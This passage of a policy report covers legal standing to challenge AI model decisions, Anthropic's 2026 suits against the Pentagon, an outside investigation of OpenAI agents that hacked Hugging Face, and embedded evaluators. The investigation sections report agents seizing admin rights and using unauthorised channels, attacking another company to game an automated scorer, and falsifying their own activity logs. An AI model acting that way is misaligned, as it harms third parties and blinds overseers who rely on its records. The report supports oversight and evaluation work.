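Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in dissent that the case fed the perception that "moneyed interests enjoy an easier road to relief" than ordinary citizens (Dewey 2025, *Diamond Alternative Energy Summary*). Kavanaugh answered that the court's recent record on standing disproved the suggestion.

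The two decisions can be reconciled. A rule that steers drivers towards electric cars will almost certainly reduce fuel companies' sales, while the link between the FDA's rules and harm to any one doctor was much weaker. But *Diamond* made it easier to prove the kind of harm that companies typically suffer, because a judge can infer lost sales without an expert. It is much harder to infer that a stranger will use an AI model to attack a member of a particular group, and courts are reluctant to base standing on guesses about what independent people will do.

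### Clearing or blocking a frontier model

No federal agency currently has to clear frontier models before their release, so people have no licensing decisions to challenge under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on lawsuits against federal agencies. Because the White House review is voluntary and unpublished, an outsider would struggle even to identify a decision to challenge there.

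| | If the agency clears the model | If the agency blocks the model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | No reason to sue | Standing is rarely in doubt |
| Rival | New competition counts as an injury, but the statute must arguably protect that interest | Usually gains from the decision |
| Business customer | Usually gains from the decision | Lost sales count as an injury, and the customer may qualify to sue |
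| Safety nonprofit | Must prove a probable harm to a member, or the denial of information that a law makes public | Usually has no complaint |

The developer's main difficulty would be finding a legal basis for its suit. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. A developer that received an export control directive, as Anthropic did in June 2026, might have standing but still have to rely on narrower claims, such as that officials had plainly exceeded their powers or breached the Constitution.

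Rivals can usually show an injury, because courts accept that a company suffers when an agency lets a competitor into its market. They must also show that their interest is "arguably within the zone of interests" that the statute protects. The Environmental Technology Council, which represented firms that treat hazardous waste, failed this test in the Sierra Club's case. Stricter rules would have brought its members more business, but Congress had not written the waste law for their benefit. A company that sells AI evaluations and sues for stricter testing could face the same objection, although the Supreme Court has since called the test undemanding.

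A business customer has a useful precedent in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*, which the Supreme Court decided on the same day as *Diamond*. The FDA had refused to let a manufacturer sell its vaping products, and shops that wanted to stock them joined the manufacturer's lawsuit. The tobacco statute lets "any person adversely affected" by such a refusal sue, and the court held, again by 7 to 2, that this included the shops. If Congress used the same words in an AI law, a software firm whose product depended on a blocked model could probably sue too.

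Of the agency's rulings on a model, a clearance is the one the nonprofit most wants to challenge in court and the hardest for it to challenge. Suing would be harder still if the agency took no action on a released model, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action.

### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

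Anthropic's litigation in 2026 shows how little a directly affected developer has to say to establish standing. The Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare because it considered Claude unsafe for those uses. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

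In one suit, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. The contents list of the court's 59-page *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) has no section on standing. Anthropic had ample evidence of injury. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries, and it expected to lose billions of dollars in revenue that year if the measures took full effect.

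Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and broken the supply chain statute. The way she allocated the burden of proof helped the company. Anthropic first had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them anyway, and it failed. It also had to produce the record behind its decision, which rested on a four-page memorandum dated after two of the three challenged measures.

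The company won only some of its claims. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also rejected its claims that five agencies had acted without legal authority, because nothing showed that those agencies had made a final decision. An outsider who challenged an informal clearance would face the same obstacle. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the government was expected to appeal.

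The other suit concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under that law, a company that receives notice of an exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). The company can normally also see the information behind a proposed designation and has 30 days to respond, but Hegseth skipped that step by invoking an exception for urgent national security needs. About one of the 60 pages in Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) covers standing.

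On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 against Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its fear that the company might design Claude to refuse national security work. Whether the company was a supply chain risk depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions, which concerned a different statute. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but the rest of the government can still use it.

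Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the judges would probably agree to rehear the case, because the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

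Outsiders took part only as amici curiae, "friends of the court" who submit arguments without being parties. The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists civil liberties groups, investors, trade associations, employees of OpenAI and Google, and 149 former judges. In October, 17 former national security officials warned that developers would hesitate to build in safeguards that could get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The court accepted most of these briefs but rejected a one-page brief from a private individual. Amici can influence judges, and Lin cited several of them as evidence that the measures had frightened others into silence. But they cannot demand documents or appeal, and they cannot continue the case if the company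 and the government settle.

People whom the government might watch have the most at stake in a ban on mass surveillance, but they would have great difficulty suing in their own name. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law under which they expected the government to intercept their conversations with contacts abroad. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that they lacked standing because they could not show that interception was "certainly impending". They had little chance of showing this, since the surveillance was secret.

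### When missing information is an injury

An outsider who cannot prove physical or financial harm may be able to claim a different injury, being denied information that the law entitles them to. In *Public Citizen v. Department of Justice* (1989), campaigners sought the records of an American Bar Association committee that advised the government on candidates for judgeships. They relied on a law that opens the work of federal advisory committees to the public. The Supreme Court held that the refusal was itself an injury, as it is under the Freedom of Information Act, and that it did not matter how many other people could make the same complaint. The campaigners lost on the merits because the Court decided that the law did not cover the committee.

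*FEC v. Akins* (1998) went further by letting plaintiffs use a disclosure law to challenge a regulator's treatment of somebody else. A group of voters complained to the Federal Election Commission that AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobbying organisation, was a political committee and should disclose its donors and spending. The commission dismissed the complaint, and election law allowed "any party aggrieved" by a dismissal to sue. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they lacked information that would help them judge candidates, which AIPAC had to publish under their reading of the law.

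The court narrowed this route in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, and the court held that those people had suffered a concrete injury. By 5 votes to 4, it denied standing to the other 6,332 class members, whose reports had stayed in the company's files. Class members also complained that TransUnion had sent them required information in the wrong format. The court replied that they had received the information and had shown no harmful consequences. It distinguished *Akins* and *Public Citizen* as cases about laws that give information to the whole public.

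A campaign group may be unable to enforce even a duty to publish if Congress imposed it for a purpose other than informing the public. In 2017 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, sued a presidential commission that had begun collecting voter data without first publishing a privacy assessment. The D.C. Circuit held that the law existed to protect people whose data the government collected, not to keep organisations informed. By the same reasoning, a nonprofit might be unable to enforce a duty to carry out AI impact assessments if Congress had imposed it only to protect users. The nonprofit would have a stronger case if the statute required publication so that the public could judge the assessments.

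### Does the rule favour companies?

The usual defence of standing is that courts should not settle general grievances about how the government does its job. Scalia argued in *Lujan* that the Constitution makes the president responsible for seeing that officials obey the law, and that judges would take over that role if anyone could sue over any breach. A more practical argument is that, without a standing rule, one determined opponent of AI could tie up the release of a model that millions of people wanted to use. In the mifepristone case, doctors asked a court to restrict a drug that other people wanted to take, and those patients were not parties.

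This defence works best when somebody else has a reason to sue. A developer will challenge an agency that unlawfully blocks its model, but has no reason to sue if the agency unlawfully clears a dangerous one, so a court may never examine that decision. The agency would face a serious risk of litigation only when it was strict, which could make officials more lenient than Congress intended. Kavanaugh's answer, that objectors can turn to the political process, is weaker when the evidence behind the clearance is confidential, because they have little to show a member of Congress.

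Jackson's charge of bias is harder to prove. Libertarian Guide's *The Court Might Favor Standing For Business Interests* calls it a "familiar refrain". Outsiders without a financial stake sometimes establish standing. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who had stopped swimming and fishing in a river because they feared a company's pollution could sue it.

Courts have also denied standing to industry. When trade associations for the petroleum and food industries challenged the EPA's approval of petrol containing 15% ethanol, Chief Judge Sentelle (2012) held that none of them had standing. The D.C. Circuit (2015) dismissed a challenge to another EPA rule because the petitioners, who relied on the interests of Occidental Oil and Gas, had not shown a substantial probability of injury. The D.C. Circuit (2023) rejected a challenge to the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger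 the public because the challengers offered no evidence that the finding had injured them or their members.

A commercial interest has not always been enough to sue in these cases, but the older ones are a weaker guide to the law today. Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, dissented from the ethanol ruling, and 13 years later he wrote the opinion in *Diamond*, so the petroleum companies would have a better chance now. The 2023 ruling would probably survive, because a plaintiff must still claim a real injury, even though *Diamond* lets judges draw sensible inferences from the facts.

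Wealth also matters because a company can usually calculate its injury in dollars and pay lawyers to prove it. A safety group has to persuade a court that a risk spread across many people is also a concrete risk to one of them.

### Standing hooks and the bills in Congress

One proposed remedy is for Congress to write "standing hooks" into AI legislation, meaning clauses that create a right whose violation counts as an injury. Justice Anthony Kennedy encouraged this in *Lujan*, where he agreed that the wildlife group should lose but wrote that Congress may "define injuries and articulate chains of causation" that courts would not otherwise recognise.

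A clause allowing anyone to sue would not be enough to give a plaintiff standing. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" sue, and the group in *Lujan* still lost. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a right to take part in a procedure is not enough by itself either. A plaintiff who also has a concrete interest at stake faces a less strict test of whether a court ruling would remedy the harm.

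The safest basis for a suit would probably follow *Akins*. Congress could require the regulator to publish a report on every model it clears, state in the statute that the public needs the report to judge the decision, and let anyone sue if the regulator rejects their request or complaint. The law would have to limit what the regulator could withhold, or the dispute would become one about trade secrets. A court could order the regulator to release a missing report but could not use that claim to decide that the model was too dangerous.

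After *Lujan*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested that Congress could give citizen plaintiffs a personal stake by offering a cash bounty to those who win. Similarly, private people have long been able to sue fraudsters on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, and the Supreme Court accepted standing in such cases in 2000. For AI, a bounty would work better for clear breaches, such as releasing a model without the required tests, than for disagreements over how much risk is acceptable.

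Such clauses would fit naturally in three proposals that are not yet law: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Because that regulator would be a federal agency, outsiders would have the rights in the APA unless the final text changed them. Any interested person could petition the agency to issue or repeal a rule, and the agency would have to respond. That right covers general rules, not the clearance of one model. Someone harmed by a final decision could sue, but would still need standing under Article III. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so it would at least produce a formal decision to challenge. A nonprofit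 would still need an injury, so the wording on publication and on who may seek review would matter more to it than the regulator's power to block a release.

The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A person already harmed by a model would have an obvious injury, but this liability would help only after the damage and would not reopen the decision to release the model.

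None of the three would override stronger state laws. Article III binds only federal courts, and some states let people sue in the public interest without showing that they were personally harmed. A state legislature could therefore give a safety group a right to sue in state court that Congress could not give it in federal court.

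## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before anyone had traced it to OpenAI, and OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later. Three outsiders, Goyal and colleagues, then examined OpenAI's records of the attack. They call their work the only external investigation, and it took place because OpenAI invited them.

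### The terms of the invitation

Two of the three, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. The third, Ryan Greenblatt, worked for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and took part as a METR contractor. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and arrived at its offices that evening. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) includes the terms of the agreement and a diary of how the work changed over the next four weeks.

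OpenAI and the investigators planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. They agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behaviour. The first six resemble questions in a proposal for such investigations that METR had just published. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It was a reasonable question, and the answer was yes, but it was also the one most likely to shift some blame away from OpenAI, because other people had designed the test.

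Three questions from METR's proposal were out of scope:

- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to correct it

The investigators could study what the agents had done, but the agreement also excluded from their review the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs.

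OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It explained that an agent first gained administrator rights over one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. However, it has also said that agents had been communicating through unauthorised channels since May and kept compromising OpenAI's systems after 13 July. Even within the period, the investigators read only one transcript from before 7 July. For anything else before that date, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed no critical steps.

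The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the activity. OpenAI said that it had shut the model down after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators needed the models because many transcripts were far too long for them to read, and they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model that had taken part in the attack. Wijk described the model as "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on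 a short leash*. The investigators found no case in which the model had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

### Data that arrived after complaints

On the first visit, the investigators started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and an incomplete copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 more transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of messages. In their first report to the company, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the data were.

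On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader dataset and said they would continue without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to continue without it because collecting the data would take substantial extra time.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators tested how complete their set of transcripts was. They took 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back on 15 and 16 August and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time, OpenAI had used a simple search for every agent that had accessed the main message channel. When the investigators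 repeated their test on the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that had sent them.

The investigators learned only on their third visit, from the extra transcripts, that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, although every case looked like a small experiment. A report based on the original two days would probably have left out the falsification.

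The burden of justification fell on the investigators, who had to use data from OpenAI to prove that OpenAI's data were incomplete. They succeeded because they could check the transcripts against the full set of messages, and because OpenAI was willing to act on the result. The published terms did not require OpenAI to extend the visit or hand over more data.

### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general language, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. The investigators' private report to the company contained more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI let them quote 30 publicly, and they paraphrased some of the rest. They also marked places where OpenAI had removed details, including how it had trained and used the unreleased model and part of the method for estimating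 how much activity was missing from the transcripts.

The investigators state at the start of their published report that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on drafts. They did not see OpenAI's own account of the incident before it and their report came out on 26 August.

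The declaration gives readers more than they usually get, since a company can often remove material from an outside report without leaving any sign. But readers have to take the investigators' word for what mattered. The investigators also wrote in a footnote that their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redacting had been influenced by the risk that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. They stood by their substantive claims but did not identify the affected passages.

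Few evaluators would volunteer this, which counts in METR's favour. The disclosure also supports a concern raised by Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, who told Reuters that laboratories can use control over access to influence what evaluators report. METR has reason to care about future invitations. It is now investigating similar incidents at Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and in November OpenAI named it as one of four outside assessors of its models.

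### Was the access worth having?

On the discussion forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that the team was far too small, that the scope was far too narrow, and that it was unacceptable to analyse the transcripts with a model that had taken part in the attack. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it, stop supplying free computing or decline to invite the same people again. This commenter praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Mother Jones also criticised how heavily the team had relied on AI analysis that Greenblatt himself described as often wrong or overconfident.

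The case for inviting outside investigators rests on what they found. In July, OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The investigators discovered that the agents could already produce the answers. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. This motive is more worrying, and an outsider could not have established it without reading the agents' reasoning.

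Hugging Face could not have done so either. It published a detailed technical account in July, with evidence from its own servers, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's files, and readers had no reason to take OpenAI's interpretation on trust. One LessWrong commenter acknowledged the outside report's limits but still thought it much better than having only OpenAI's version. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

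I expect that an invitation works best for questions the company also wants answered, and OpenAI had good reason to want to know why its agents behaved this way.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures, including what the company knew and when.

The public has only OpenAI's account of when it discovered the breach and how it responded. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week afterward, and that it conceded some early signals could have prompted a faster response. These admissions are easier to believe because they are damaging to OpenAI, but the terms of the investigation did not let the investigators check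 them. That is a more serious defect than the length of the visit, which OpenAI extended when the investigators showed that they needed more time.

### California's reporting threshold

No outsider could have insisted on better terms. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The California State Assembly lists four kinds:

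- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring

Nobody died or was injured, and the known damage was far below the catastrophic level, so only the deception category could apply. That category also requires that the deception happen outside a test designed to elicit it and that it show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

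In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the incident. KQED interpreted the law as excluding the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read that exclusion more narrowly, because the test measured hacking ability and OpenAI had not designed it to provoke deception. They considered the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to meet. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

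Snow said this five days before the visit on which the investigators learned about the falsified records. When Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to conceal anything. The new evidence strengthens the argument that the agents used deception, although the investigators thought they were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer and seldom to deceive people. The evidence may not change the legal answer, since the catastrophic risk condition remains. But it shows a weakness in the threshold, because the evidence that could settle whether OpenAI had to report was in OpenAI's own files, and the state had no investigators there.

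Outsiders would not have learned much from a report either. Arnold and Llerena note that the law requires a report to include little more than the date and a short summary, and they argue that authorities need investigative powers to get the rest. The report goes to the state, not to the public. When the office publishes its own summaries, it must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute.

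An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered this incident. However, a yearly audit of safety practices differs from a right to investigate after something goes wrong. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now wants California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes OpenAI's proposal to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. This new duty would not give outsiders any new access.

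Public officials had more options than outsiders, but had obtained little information by early September. Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for key records, mostly without success, according to Mission Local. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had announced an investigation. He can compel a company to produce documents, but his task is to decide whether it broke the law, and he does not have to publish what he finds.

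### The power to enter

One of the LessWrong critics wanted "NTSB-level access", referring to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section lets a Board employee who shows credentials and a written notice enter the property where an accident happened and do anything necessary to investigate it. During reasonable hours, the employee may also inspect any related record, process, control or facility. The Board alone decides how to carry out tests and who may watch, and it can require manufacturers to supply design data. An airline cannot limit it to seven questions or choose which dates it examines. An accident is enough to justify an investigation, so the Board does not have to persuade the company to let it in or worry that a harsh report will keep it out of the next investigation. It still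 depends on manufacturers' engineers to explain their aircraft, as METR depended on OpenAI's researchers. The power belongs to a federal agency, so a journalist or campaign group that wanted to examine the wreckage would still have to wait for the Board's findings.

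## Evaluators chosen by the companies they examine

No AI company has to admit an inspector with the Board's powers. After the Hugging Face attack, the leading developers instead offered places to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The companies still choose whom to invite, but this access can go much deeper than a few days of testing.

### Pledges and an accord

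Earlier invitations often gave evaluators little time. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release and cut down its plans to fit, but got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice.

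On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He thought the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised "employee-like access" the same day. Within days OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors, Reuters reported.

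Later that month executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. The accord does not specify how the reviews should work. President Trump has called it "morally binding", which gives an evaluator no legal claim against a company that turns it away.

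### Tiers at Anthropic and projects at OpenAI

Anthropic's first choice, announced in mid-September, was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, added that METR had started work with employee-like access. Six METR staff now have desks, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

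Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. The third tier, which METR occupies, adds employee-like access.

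On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It divided the work by project and promised assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. All four can publish, but OpenAI may first remove confidential information and may ask for a delay.

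| Evaluator | Access | Company's power over publication | Are the terms worse for newcomers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Close to an internal risk assessor's, without customer data, legally privileged files or model architecture | Narrow redactions, no veto | No: METR has the top tier after a year of earlier reviews |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Approval before publication | Yes, but Anthropic may improve them after this review |
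| Faculty at Anthropic | More limited than METR's as of October | More than over METR; Anthropic reserves approval of new firms' reports | Yes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods; staff whom OpenAI selects | Redactions and requests for delay; limits on using what staff say | Terms vary by project |
| METR at OpenAI | The company's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Redactions and requests for delay | Terms vary by project |
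| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, to find what they miss | Redactions and requests for delay | Terms vary by project |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models during training | Redactions and requests for delay; OpenAI's researchers are the main readers | Terms vary by project |

Anthropic deliberately gives new evaluators worse terms. It told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve a new firm's reports while the firm learns how Anthropic's models operate and the two build a working relationship. Probation is reasonable, since an inexperienced evaluator might misread a test or mishandle a secret. But the public first sees a new evaluator's work in reports the company has approved, so an evaluator with a low opinion of Anthropic's safety work would find it hard to build a reputation.

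OpenAI's terms also differ between evaluators. Within the training run that OpenAI chose, METR can set its own priorities and look for failures that the company's tests missed. Apollo is limited to four agreed claims, one of which is that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he welcomed it.

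### The October dispute over publication

The companies had pledged editorial freedom, but two people familiar with the talks over written terms told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Another source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, a week before the company announced METR's terms.

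Both companies disputed this account. Anthropic said it did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

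The sources could still be right despite these replies. Anthropic limited its assurance to evaluators it already knew. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company that decides what is confidential can use such a clause much like a veto.

OpenAI had also recently departed from the practice it described. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. OpenAI's staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary, and the two nonprofits could not independently reveal what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.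 Both nonprofits said they expected more openness in future.

METR's terms with Anthropic are better. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, followed about 11 weeks of studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk freely, but they disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They also listed which important evidence they could and could not discuss.

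In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold. METR also said that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration in AI development, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted. A company with a veto over the review might well have blocked these criticisms.

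Redaction is still a serious problem for readers. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine it. A trusted evaluator's account would be nearly enough if the evidence were clear-cut, but other experts would want to weigh ambiguous evidence for themselves, and redaction prevents that.

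Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings. But what an employee says in confidence may be most useful when OpenAI would rather not confirm it, and Apollo must then find separate proof inside a company that controls its access.

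### What became of employee-like access

Critics compared the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her objections and the company's reply.

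OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships. OpenAI added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, called the access deep and said it covered the tools and models most important to the safety claims under study.

Three safety employees dismissed by OpenAI said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. When the November terms came out, he called Altman's September statement an "awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI tied the new programme to the White House accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge.

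Boise State Public Radio did not report OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, and the three employees' worries do not show that the company was punishing them. But Korbak had dealt with evaluators from the inside, so his opinion of what they need deserves weight. Evaluators also depend on people in his position to tell them which records exist, so losing such a contact can hurt an investigation, whatever the reason.

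### Why the companies want to choose

An embedded evaluator learns far more than someone who only queries a finished model. After reading training records for weeks, the evaluator may know which methods work, which failed and how much computing power each one took. Redaction can keep this out of a published report, but the evaluator will still know it. The company's main protection is to choose whom it lets in and bind them by contract, so trade secrets affect the choice of evaluator as well as the text of the report.

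The danger is greater because the same few organisations work for rival laboratories. METR has a team inside Anthropic while it prepares to examine OpenAI's largest training run. Anthropic withholds its model architecture from evaluators for this reason, although it says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. It also prevents METR researchers who work with it on other projects from seeing what the embedded team sees, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Reuters reported that the laboratories had discussed having their employees watch embedded evaluators.

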